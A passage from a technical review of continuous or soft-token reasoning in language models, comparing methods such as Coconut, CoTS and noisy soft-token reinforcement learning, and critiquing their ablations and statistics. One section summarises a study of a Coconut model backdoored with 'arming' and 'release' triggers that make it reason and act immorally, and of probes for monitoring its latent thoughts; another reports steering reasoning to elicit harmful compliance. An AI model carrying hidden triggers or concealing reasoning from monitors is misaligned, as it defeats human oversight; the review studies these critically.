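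That share is small in practice. H reaches 1 only if every token in the vocabulary is equally probable. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even choice between two tokens gives an H of only 0.06. With β = 1, the mixture then gets 3% of the weight. Half of that goes to the sampled token, which leaves 1.5% for the alternative.

Yu and colleagues' CoTS (Competitive Token Selection) allows more. It looks only at the top two probabilities and gives the mixture the share

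α = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

This is one half when the two are equal and close to zero when the first dominates. The sampled token always keeps at least half of the weight. In the main run on Qwen3.5-9B, α averaged about 0.04.

For an even choice between two tokens, the methods divide the weight as follows.

| Method | Leading token | Other token | Is the leader random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete CoT | 100% | 0% | yes |
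| Mixture of Inputs, β = 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | yes |
| Gumbel noise, τ = 0.5 (median) | 90% | 10% | yes |
| CoTS | 75% | 25% | yes |
| Plain soft token | 50% | 50% | no leader |

Each of the three methods in the middle beat sampling on average for every model its inventors tested it on. Plain soft tokens did too in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, but those tests also used Cold Stop. The three middle methods choose the leading token at random and give it most of the weight, so a model that follows the leading token would behave much as it does under ordinary sampling.

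Zhuang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and report average gains of 1.3 to 2.4 points on their four models. On AIME and CountDown, they took the best of 72 combinations of settings for Mixture of Inputs but the best of only 12 for sampling, which has no β. Trying more combinations gives a higher maximum by luck alone. The mean gain was 2.3 points on these two benchmarks and 1.3 on the two where they fixed the settings in advance. They also averaged over the whole grid of settings, and Mixture of Inputs still scored higher than sampling almost everywhere, so some of the gain is probably real.

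The effect of β fits poorly with the parallelism argument. Keeping alternatives open should help in CountDown, a number game that requires search, but accuracy on it was below average for small β and best when β was above 1, which brings the input closest to the single sampled token. AIME showed the opposite pattern.

CoTS has larger reported gains. It raised the average score over six benchmarks from 81.85% to 86.76% on Gemma-4-12B, from 71.82% to 77.72% on Qwen3.5-4B, and from 76.27% to 81.48% on Qwen3.5-9B. These figures come from a single random seed, and the average gives each of the three 30-problem AIME contests the same weight as GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems. On Qwen3.5-9B, nine more solved AIME problems account for 5.0 of the 5.2 points gained.

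Yu and colleagues ran CoTS with the Gemma model on the AIME problems using four seeds, and the scores stayed between 81 and 83%, compared with 76% for sampling, which they ran only once. On Qwen3.5-9B, replacing the adaptive share with a constant 4% lowered the average to 78.97%, which they take as evidence for adapting the share at each step. But changing the number of tokens in the mixture from 9 to 13 lowered it almost as much, to 79.24%, so differences of two points may not mean much.

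Shi and colleagues alternate between blocks of soft tokens and blocks of ordinary tokens. The model writes ordinary text for at least 512 steps, switches to soft tokens when its entropy is higher than at the start of the block, and returns to text as soon as the entropy drops. They report gains of 1.8 to 2.7 points over sampling on their main benchmarks.

The reported average of 62.88% on Qwen3-1.7B uses the best result for each benchmark across 11 values of one setting. The best single value gives an average of 61.85%, and the mean over all 11 values is 60.7%, half a percentage point above sampling.

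### Comparisons with voting

None of these six papers on untrained models uses self-consistency as a baseline. They compare one soft trace with one sampled or greedy trace, which is fair in terms of computation but doesn't test whether a mixture can replace voting across several sampled traces.

Even without that test, it is fairly clear that ordinary language models don't use the whole mixture when given plain soft tokens. The path-sum argument implies that the most probable answer after one soft chain should match a vote over an unlimited number of sampled traces. But in most of the experiments, one soft chain did worse than one sampled trace. Voting over several soft chains would add little, because they all contain the same reasoning.

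Adding noise to soft tokens lets the answers differ between runs, so they can be put to a vote. An equal-compute test would compare a vote over k noisy chains with a vote over k sampled traces. Wu and colleagues ran each competition problem 32 times, so they had the data for this test, but they reported only the average accuracy.

In tests of base Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MATH500, soft tokens with Gumbel noise achieved higher pass@k than sampled tokens at every k from 1 to 32. This result provides little evidence about maj@k, because more varied answers raise pass@k even when the most common answer is no better.

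Shi and colleagues also report pass@k for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. Their method reached its highest score with 13 samples, while ordinary sampling took 46 to reach its own highest score. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single hard problem can determine where a curve stops rising.

Of the six, only Shi and colleagues compare computation at equal accuracy. To get 90% of MATH500 right, Qwen3-8B needed 1.36 times as much computation with ordinary sampling as with their method, and to get 80% right, 2.18 times as much. Their method saves this computation by capping the number of switches between soft and ordinary tokens and forcing the model to answer once it reaches the cap. One could also force a model that reasons only in words to answer early, so a fair test of soft tokens would give both models such a limit.

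## Do models trained on continuous thoughts rely on them?

Models that never trained on mixtures had no training signal for using them, so their results are weak evidence about models that did train on them. Hao and colleagues trained Coconut models to reason in hidden-state thoughts and reported that the thoughts contain a search over several routes. Other groups have since deleted the thoughts from trained models or swapped them between questions. In most of these tests, accuracy barely changed.

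### Replacing written steps one at a time

Coconut's training begins with ordinary written solutions. The first stage replaces the first written step of each solution with c thoughts. The second stage replaces the first two steps with 2c thoughts, and so on until only the answer remains in words. The model is trained only to predict the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes after.

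Training is slow because each thought needs the previous one as input. With six thoughts, the model makes six passes in sequence and then a seventh for the text.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, using two thoughts per step on GSM8K arithmetic and one per step on the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA. They also trained variants to find out which part of the method mattered. One variant removed the written steps in stages without replacing them. Another replaced them with pause tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute at but don't carry the previous hidden state back to the first layer. The table gives accuracies in percent.

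| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete CoT | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Stages with no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Stages with pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored 19.5 points higher than discrete CoT, and the variant with no continuous thoughts scored 18 points higher. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from gradually deleting the written steps during training, which seems to teach the model to solve the puzzle while reading the question.

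Continuous thoughts helped most on GSM8K and hardly at all on the task where Coconut beat discrete CoT. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 8.8 points below discrete CoT, though it generated about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. The thoughts added 10 points over pause tokens, so feeding back the hidden state helped more than the extra positions alone. Accuracy also rose when the number of thoughts per step went from one to two.

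*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports a rerun that reproduced these scores, with Coconut scoring 34.2% on GSM8K, 99.9% on ProntoQA and 96.3% on ProsQA.

### Signs of a search

A user can end Coconut's continuous phase early and make the model write the remaining steps. Hao and colleagues did this after each thought to see which category the model would name. In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four invented categories, including "lempus" and "grimpus". After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" but not from "lempus".

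A model that had committed to "lempus" would have continued from there. Hao and colleagues therefore compare the process to breadth-first search, which examines every option one step away before any that are two steps away. Across the test set, the second and third candidates had a noticeable share of the probability after the first thought and a smaller share after the second. The model was also better at telling right categories from wrong ones near the end of a route, which is a reason to delay the choice.

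But any model that is unsure of its next word spreads its probability over several candidates. The switch to "rorpus" doesn't require a stored search either, because the question is still in the context and the model could work out each prediction from it without using the first thought. Researchers have to interfere with the thoughts to tell these explanations apart.

### Taking the thoughts away

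Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this with untrained models, fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch.

In the untrained models, they replaced a soft token with the embedding of its top word at every fiftieth step. In QwQ-32B, the hidden states before and after the swap had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about that of a 96% to 4% split between two words, so the swap changed the input very little. They also gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weight, and the hidden states in the middle layers still came to resemble those for the top word alone. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the model follows the leading word. With equal mixtures of three words, QwQ still solved 94.0% of MATH500, down from 97.1% in ordinary use. It may be able to work out from the context which of the three words belongs there.

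For the fine-tuned models, they repeated Coconut's training on ProsQA and then deleted all the thoughts. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right candidate a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Model | Discrete CoT | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
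| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest drop, 1.0 point, is three questions out of 300. Using the logit lens, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer ranked highest among the puzzle's categories from Coconut's first reasoning position onwards. In the model that reasons in words, the correct next category ranked highest during the early steps, and the final answer did so only at the end. They conclude that Coconut learned a shortcut, finding the answer in a single pass and then copying it through the thoughts.

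Possible exceptions are the 17 of 500 test questions that the Coconut model answered correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them. The final answer did not dominate the early positions on those questions, so the thoughts may help the model reach the answer when one pass isn't enough.

The models trained from scratch behaved very differently. On a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, deleting the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Under the logit lens, the correct next node had the largest share at the intermediate steps, but its neighbours kept a significant share. This is the study's main evidence for superposition, and it fits the theorem that two layers are enough to search a graph in this way.

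The drop to 13.8% probably exaggerates how much the model depends on the content of its thoughts. That accuracy is well below the 50% that guessing between the two candidates would give. In training, the model had to name the first node of the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on. The number of thoughts therefore indicates which node to name, and without any thoughts the model may name a different one. The drop also varied between training runs. Over three runs, the two-layer model's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 30.9% on average.

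### Pretraining, depth and width

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Predicting the next token rewards a model for settling on one word, so its last layers learn to do that even when the input is a mixture. To test this, they fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B at different points in its pretraining. The entropy of the model's output started near the maximum and fell as training went on. But training makes a model more certain of its next word after almost any input, so lower entropy doesn't show that the model has discarded all but one of the mixed tokens.

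One of their own experiments also counts against an explanation based only on pretraining. Some of the small models first learned to solve the puzzles in words, and they still kept several neighbouring nodes under consideration after Coconut training. The fine-tuned and from-scratch models differed in their task training too. The fine-tuned models started with complete written solutions in English, while the standard from-scratch models learned to name one node at a time and never saw a complete solution.

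Depth may matter as well, since a deeper model can do more in a single pass. In the appendix, averages over three runs show that deleting the thoughts lowered scores by about 65 points with two layers, but only 15 with eight and 17 with twelve. This suggests that depth can lead to shortcuts, although the main text reports that deleting the thoughts hurt even 12-layer models badly and concludes that depth doesn't have this effect.

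The width of the vector had a clearer effect. These are the accuracies of the two-layer model.

| Width | With thoughts | Thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 |

Narrow models were not very accurate and hardly used their thoughts. Adding layers didn't make up for the lack of width. Even with twelve layers, no model with a width of 64 or less exceeded 68.3% accuracy. This fits the capacity argument, because a vector needs room for all the nodes the search has reached. Zhu and colleagues' construction needs a width of more than three times the vocabulary size, or a little over 120 here, and the trained models needed about three times that width to pass 90%. As in the MNNS experiments, though, the extra width may help with processing as much as with storage.

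Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take a second experiment as further evidence that width matters, but it is less convincing. They made the models deeper and narrower while keeping them at about 15 million parameters, and accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers of width 768 to 72.4% with twelve layers of width 320. The narrower vector can't explain the fall, because twelve layers at the full width of 768 averaged 71.7%. The deep models seem to have trained less well at either width.

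### What lenses and deletions can show

The logit lens finds only what the output matrix can turn into words. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, compared it with a Jacobian lens, which first estimates how a vector in a middle layer will affect the last layer. When a model with 14 billion parameters wrote about chess, the Jacobian lens at layer 28 identified the piece the model was about to name roughly 94% of the time, but the logit lens at the same layer almost never did. Failing to find something with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

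A lens may detect something that plays no part in the model's answer. Kshirsagar gives an example from research on CODI. This method trains a model to answer correctly and to match the hidden states of a model reasoning in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). Goyal and colleagues found that CODI's thoughts alternate between storing results and computing new ones. Aswal and colleagues then found the same alternation in control models that lacked CODI's feedback loop or its training curriculum.

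Deleting the continuous thoughts tests whether the answer depends on them, but it doesn't reveal what they contain. If accuracy stays the same, the model can answer without the thoughts, though it may still use them when they are present. A sharp drop in accuracy may be caused by the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the thoughts. A fairer test is to replace them with thoughts from another question, which resemble the model's usual input but have the wrong content.

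### Thoughts from other questions

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* describes this test on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models learned to reason with five thoughts on ProntoQA. They then answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, first with their reasoning for each question and then with reasoning from other questions.

| Model | Words, own | Words, swapped | Thoughts, own | Thoughts, swapped |
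|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

(The first score for Llama 2 is the same as for the much stronger Qwen 2.5, so it may be a misprint.)

Swapping written reasoning reduced the accuracy of two of the models to the level of guessing among four options. When continuous thoughts were swapped instead, between 8% and 23% of the answers changed, so the thoughts had some influence, but accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points.

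The comparison is somewhat biased against continuous thoughts. The models had learned to use them only on logic puzzles and had not been trained to use them for exam questions. Written reasoning also tends to state its conclusion, so swapping in another text may give the model a wrong answer to copy.

Another test pushed the reasoning vectors in a direction that makes a harmful request look harmless. This got the two Llama models to comply in 50% and 58% of cases when they reasoned in words, compared with 5% and 0% when they used continuous thoughts. For Qwen the two rates were close, at 12% and 10%. The intervention on written reasoning was probably larger, because a written chain usually has many more tokens to push than the five continuous thoughts.

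The evidence that continuous thoughts encourage shortcuts is harder to interpret. After Coconut training on exam questions where option C was correct 75% of the time, Llama 3 chose option C in about 70% of its mistakes, compared with about 30% after balanced training. The experiment did not include a model trained to reason in words on the same biased questions, and such a model might have favored option C too.

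In a second experiment, a misleading passage accompanied each question. Errors caused by the passage rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But by then the model had also seen the biased data twice.

### Thoughts that hardly depend on the board

Kshirsagar ran a wider set of interventions on a chess model. Qwen3-14B first learned to analyse positions in five written sections, and Coconut training then replaced each of the first two sections with two continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards that depended first on whether the move was legal. The table gives the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions before reinforcement learning and on 1,000 positions after it.

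| What replaced the four thoughts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48 | 56.7 |
| One fixed average thought | 48 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (thoughts deleted) | 44 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 46.1 |
| Vectors of zeros | 1 | 11.3 |

Replacing the thoughts with the average thought or with random vectors made no statistically significant difference. Deleting them had a small but significant effect after reinforcement learning. Performance collapsed only when zeros replaced the thoughts, but training never included a vector of zeros, so the collapse doesn't show that the model depends on the content of its thoughts.

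The thoughts were also nearly the same for every chess position, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. Hidden states often have a large part in common, and the similarity was already 0.87 before chess training, so the thoughts could still differ in small but useful ways. The test with random vectors is better evidence because it would have destroyed those differences too.

Kshirsagar concludes that thoughts improve the model by shaping its weights during training, and that the model doesn't use them afterwards. The ProsQA variants without thoughts support the same conclusion. But this chess model may not have had much useful reasoning to store. It chose the same move as the chess engine Stockfish only about 10% of the time, roughly as often as random legal moves would.

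Models may rely more on continuous thoughts in mathematics. Yang and colleagues built a model that switches between words and hidden-state reasoning, then altered or removed its thoughts on problems it had solved using them. According to Kshirsagar, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when zeros replaced the thoughts, to 81.0% when the model skipped them, and to 90.5% when random vectors replaced them. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts matter.

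Some of that loss arises because the test included only problems the model normally solved, so an intervention could only lower the score. If we count only the chess positions where the model normally played a legal move, random vectors would lower the score by 5.8 points and deletion would lower it by 7.8. Skipping the thoughts in mathematics still lowered the score by more than twice as much, which is consistent with Coconut's 10-point gain over pause tokens on GSM8K. However, all three percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 21, so the test set may have been very small.

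### Counting superposed chains

Deng and colleagues report that fine-tuned language models can follow several chains of reasoning at once, which seems to contradict the finding that Coconut takes a shortcut. In their method, an encoder compresses each group of two or four written tokens into one soft token. The encoder is trained so that the rest of the solution can be recovered from the soft tokens so far. The language model then learns to produce the same soft tokens itself.

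With tokens merged in pairs, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 55.8% on four sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 53.8% for discrete CoT, and used 10 reasoning tokens instead of 57. Merging in pairs should only halve the length, as it does in Deng and colleagues' worked example, so the discrete CoT baseline was probably wordier than the solutions they compressed. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with soft tokens than with discrete CoT, scoring 79.8% versus 73.8% on MATH500 and 19.2% versus 17.7% on AIME 2024. But Deng and colleagues limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens, and the discrete CoT traces on AIME averaged 4,016, so many probably reached the limit before finishing.

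To count the chains, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each GSM8K problem. They lined up each solution m with the T soft tokens and added up the probability that each soft token gave to that solution's words at that point. Calling this sum aₘₜ, and using a tiny constant ε to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the score of a solution is

sₘ = (1/T) Σₜ log(aₘₜ + ε)

A softmax turns the scores into shares Pₘ, and the effective number of chains is

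N = exp(−Σ Pₘ log Pₘ)

N is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares. N averaged between 3 and 4, and Deng and colleagues treat any value above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning.

Averaging the logarithms makes the shares look much more equal than they are. Suppose that at each of ten steps, one solution's words get a probability of 0.6 and another's get 0.3. The formula gives shares of two to one and N = 1.89, which counts as parallel. But the probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities at each step, which makes the first solution 1,024 times as likely as the second. Shares based on these products would give N = 1.01.

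A worse flaw in the measure is that if the soft tokens give no probability to any of four solutions, all four get the same score and N is 4, its highest value. Alternative solutions to one problem also share many numbers and symbols, so a soft token that merges successive words of one solution will partly match the others. This could explain why N was higher for models that merged four words than for those that merged two.

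The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The soft tokens probably matter for arithmetic. A method that trains the same 1-billion-parameter model to reason without intermediate tokens scored 19.8% on GSM8K, against 52.4% with soft tokens. But a model can rely on soft tokens without holding several chains in them, and N can't distinguish a superposition from a compressed single chain. A better test would remove one solution's words from the mixtures and check whether the model loses only that solution.

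### What a person can read in the thoughts

You can read a soft token by listing its most heavily weighted words. In models not trained on continuous thoughts, the top words form ordinary text, but the alternatives are less informative. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that at uncertain steps, the competing options were mostly punctuation marks, such as "(" and "{", or prepositions. They suggest that useful parallel reasoning must combine whole strategies, which a mixture of single words may not be able to express.

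Training can make even the top words unreadable. For a problem about selling duck eggs, the top words in one of Deng and colleagues' models were "47 <<000=>>9218 <<18", followed by the correct answer, 18. Their training required that another network, but not a person, be able to recover the solution from the soft tokens.

A hidden-state thought doesn't come with a list of words, so reading one requires a lens or a probe. Hao and colleagues decoded the first thought in an arithmetic problem and found numbers from the intermediate calculations. Kshirsagar found mostly incoherent words in the chess model's thoughts, even with the Jacobian lens, which worked well on written analysis.

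A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a vector without translating the rest. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) used probes to look for misaligned reasoning in a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. The data were 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. In training, prompts with an "arming" trigger were paired with immoral reasoning, but the final action was still moral unless the prompt also contained a "release" trigger.

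| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | moral | 93.8% |
| Both | immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained the probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested whether it could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither. The model's actions were nearly the same in both test cases. The probe was right 89.4% of the time from the first thought but only 58.3% from the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee interprets this as evidence that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it, and recommends that monitors concentrate on the early thoughts.

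In both comparisons, however, only one side contains the arming trigger, so the probe may be detecting traces of the trigger, which could also fade from one thought to the next. A control would be a trigger that doesn't change the reasoning, which the probe should not detect.

Both triggers also stay in the context while the model answers, so the model could have learned to act immorally whenever both appear, whatever its thoughts contain. Deleting the thoughts or swapping them between prompts would test this, as it did for ProsQA and MMLU. If the model still acted immorally, its behaviour wouldn't depend on the thoughts that a probe would monitor.

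## Does reinforcement learning with continuous tokens beat ordinary training?

Coconut and the methods modelled on it learn from written solutions, so their continuous tokens start out as substitutes for words. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the final answer, so a model can find its own use for continuous tokens. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with continuous tokens has mostly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt and beaten it when the model gets several attempts (pass@k). The continuous tokens seem to contribute little to either result.

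### A chain with nothing to reinforce

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a group of traces for one question and a program checks the answers. Each trace then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(trace)

Here π(trace) is the probability the model gave to the trace, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the advantage A is the trace's reward minus the average reward of the other traces in its group. Suppose 8 of 32 traces are right and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The advantage is then 0.77 for a right trace and −0.26 for a wrong one. The update makes every token choice in the right traces more likely and every choice in the wrong ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

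A plain soft-token chain is deterministic, so its probability is 1 whatever the parameters are, and log π and its gradient are always zero. Only the answer tokens contribute to the gradient in this formula. A program could instead trace each parameter's effect backwards through every step of the chain, but Butt and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of memory, and that the memory required limited Coconut to six thoughts.

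### Randomness with a known probability

Making the chain random isn't enough, because the update also requires the probability of whatever the model fed back. Butt and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the soft token z. If the result is z̃, then

log π(z̃) = −‖z̃ − z‖² / (2σ²) + constant

In the route-finding example, z is (0.72, 0.26). Suppose the noise moves it to (0.62, 0.46) and the trace ends in a correct answer. Training then moves z towards the noisy point, giving less weight to "left" and more to "right". If the answer is wrong, training moves z away from the noisy point.

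*SofT-GRPO* objects that this formula can't identify which token deserves the credit. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so different mixtures can have the same average, and a noisy vector almost never equals any mixture of a few tokens. The gradient is still correct, since the method needs only the probability of the vector that the model received, but it may be a less precise signal.

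Multi-token sampling (MTS) gets its randomness from the K tokens it draws at each step. Their joint probability is the product of K separate ones, which can change quickly. GRPO compares the new probability of each step with the old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a narrow range, which is 0.9 to 1.1 times the old value in Gozeten and colleagues' experiments. If four tokens each become 5% more likely, their product rises by 22%, well outside that range. Gozeten and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the ratios:

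r = [Π (new probability / old probability)]^(1/K)

This gives 1.05 in the example. It also makes the gradient for each continuous step K times smaller than the exact probability would, so training changes the reasoning more slowly relative to the answer. *Multiplex Thinking* uses the full product instead.

With Gumbel noise, *SofT-GRPO* treats the random numbers gᵢ that the program adds to the log-probabilities as the model's action. The density of one draw is exp(−g − e⁻ᵍ), and holding the perturbed scores fixed while the parameters change gives the gradient

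Σ (1 − exp(−gᵢ)) ∇ log pᵢ

With draws of 0.1 for "left" and 1.5 for "right", the factors are 0.10 and 0.78. A correct answer therefore mainly reinforces "right" but also reinforces "left" somewhat, whereas ordinary training reinforces only the sampled token.

### Equal accuracy, with exceptions on both sides

Butt and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, the harder MATH, and DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 problems. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Qwen 2.5 3B on MATH. They ran each setup three times with ordinary tokens and three times with noisy soft tokens. In a third version, called fuzzy tokens, they kept the noise but lowered the temperature to 0.0001. At that temperature the mixture is almost always a single token, so this version tests the noise without the mixing.

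They describe single-attempt accuracy as broadly comparable. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Every model reasoned in words, using greedy decoding.

| Model and training data | Ordinary | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 40.4 | 45.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 50.6 | 49.9 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 50.8 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
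| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 35.1 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 57.5 | 56.6 | 54.0 |

The two methods tie overall, but the results differ clearly by training data. Models trained on MATH or DeepScaleR scored higher with ordinary tokens than with soft tokens on all nine tests, by 3.4 points on average. Models trained on GSM8K scored higher with soft tokens on all six.

When models were trained on GSM8K, soft training won mostly because it avoided damaging them. Ordinary training on these easy problems cut the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.4% to 20.2%. Soft training left it at 44.7%, and the soft-trained model's average over the three tests was slightly below the untrained model's 48.9%. So ordinary reinforcement learning beat soft tokens in the runs where it worked well.

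### Diversity that training didn't destroy

Training with continuous ("soft") tokens gave a higher pass@32 than training with ordinary tokens in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For the small Llama model trained on GSM8K, pass@32 on that benchmark was 97.9% after soft training and 94.1% after ordinary training. The model had scored 96.8% before any training, so 2.7 points of the 3.8-point gap arose because ordinary training lowered the score.

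| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 77.0 | 68.6 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 77.0 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 77.0 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 77.0 | 52.3 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 75.4 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.2 |

On the Llama models, ordinary training lowered pass@32 by 9.3 points on average, while soft training raised it by 2.0. Without the 8-billion-parameter run that went badly, ordinary training lowered it by 4.1 points and soft training raised it by 1.7. Roughly 70 to 80% of the gap between the two methods is therefore diversity lost in ordinary training.

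Training with fuzzy tokens preserved almost as much pass@32 performance as training with soft tokens. Over all 15 comparisons, average pass@32 was 70.3% for ordinary training, 78.9% for fuzzy and 79.2% for soft. Fuzzy training hardly ever mixes tokens but achieved 96% of soft training's gain over ordinary training, so mixing can't be the main cause of that gain.

A simpler explanation is that noisy training changes the model less. Butt and colleagues found that ordinary training made the Llama models much more certain of their next tokens, while soft and fuzzy training left their original pattern of uncertainty roughly unchanged. On ARC, a test of science questions unrelated to the training, the small Llama model's average loss on the correct answer rose from 2.86 to 3.19 after ordinary training on MATH, but only to 2.92 after soft training. The formula for fuzzy tokens may explain part of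 this, because at a temperature of 0.0001 the fed-back vector responds to the parameters only when the top two logits are within about a thousandth of each other, so most reasoning steps get almost no gradient.

If that explanation is right, other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point might work just as well, such as training for fewer steps or penalizing drift from the original model. Butt and colleagues' ordinary baseline includes no such penalty.

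### Training in mixtures, answering in words

Butt and colleagues tested every trained model with each kind of token, and words generally worked best, even for the models trained on soft tokens. The table shows the small Llama model's results after training with soft tokens on GSM8K.

| Reasoning at test time | GSM8K, one greedy attempt | GSM8K, pass@32 | MATH-500, one greedy attempt | MATH-500, pass@32 |
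|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 77.2 | 97.9 | 43.5 | 84.8 |
| Soft tokens | 74.5 | 94.2 | 42.0 | 79.6 |

(Soft tokens do win when the model samples a single answer and the words use a temperature of 1, by 74.1% to 70.5% on GSM8K. That temperature is too high for a single attempt, and greedy decoding in words beats both.)

This is hard to reconcile with the parallelism argument. If training had taught the model to carry several lines of reasoning in each mixture, forcing it to pick one word at a time should have made it worse, but it did slightly better with one attempt and clearly better with 32. The soft tokens appear to have helped by adding variation during training, and the finished model did not need them.

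A model trained this way is convenient for developers because it runs on standard software and produces reasoning that people can read. People can't tell from a released model's readable reasoning whether its developer used continuous tokens to train it.

### Can reward alone teach superposition?

Small models offer a more direct test, because supervised training on superposed targets had already shown how much a mixture can help with MNNS. Gozeten and colleagues took one-layer models that had learned to write single correct traces and applied reinforcement learning with K sampled tokens per step. K = 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning. The figures are accuracies.

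| Width | Before | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39.76 | 49.01 | 52.60 | 49.69 |
| 32 | 43.50 | 51.61 | 55.66 | 50.38 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Sampling three tokens added about four points, and sampling six added almost nothing or made results worse. One-layer models trained on superposed targets had scored above 70% at the smaller width and above 84% at the larger one, so rewarding the final answer produced only a fraction of the improvement that those targets did.

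Reinforcement learning also moved the models away from superposition at the first step, where delaying the choice of sign matters most. With K = 3 and a width of 24, first-step entropy fell from 0.37 to 0.06, whereas an even split between the two signs has an entropy of 0.69. But entropy rose at the third step in the wider model, so some alternatives remained open there.

On the logic puzzles, reinforcement learning helped models trained on single paths more than models trained on superposed targets. With K = 12, the single-path model rose from 68.5% to 72.8% on ProsQA and from 59.6% to 74.0% on ProntoQA, while the CoT2 model gained 0.8 and 2.3 points. These comparisons include only K = 6, 8 and 12, so they don't separate the effect of mixing from that of reinforcement learning.

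Gozeten and colleagues then tried a pretrained language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K with K = 4. The model reasoned only in words for the first half of training, after which they gradually introduced 16 or 32 continuous tokens per response. They did one run for each of four length limits.

| Length limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy, ordinary training | Average length, ordinary | Accuracy, MTS training | Average length, MTS |
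|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 97.3 | 41.3 | 114.8 |
| 128 | 27.6 | 34.3 | 104.8 | 36.2 | 96.6 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 27.2 | 84.0 | 27.1 | 83.7 |
| 80 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 73.9 | 27.0 | 67.0 |

Drawing extra tokens from the same probabilities takes almost no computation, so the number of steps is a fair measure of computation here. At the longest limit, the MTS model led by 4.3 points, but its responses were 18% longer. At the shortest, it led by 5.5 points with responses 9% shorter, which is the best evidence in the table that continuous tokens save steps. But the lead disappears at a limit of 96, and because each setup was run only once, we can't tell how much of this pattern is luck. In Butt and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs of the same setup often differed by a point or two.

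### Mixing two tokens on puzzles

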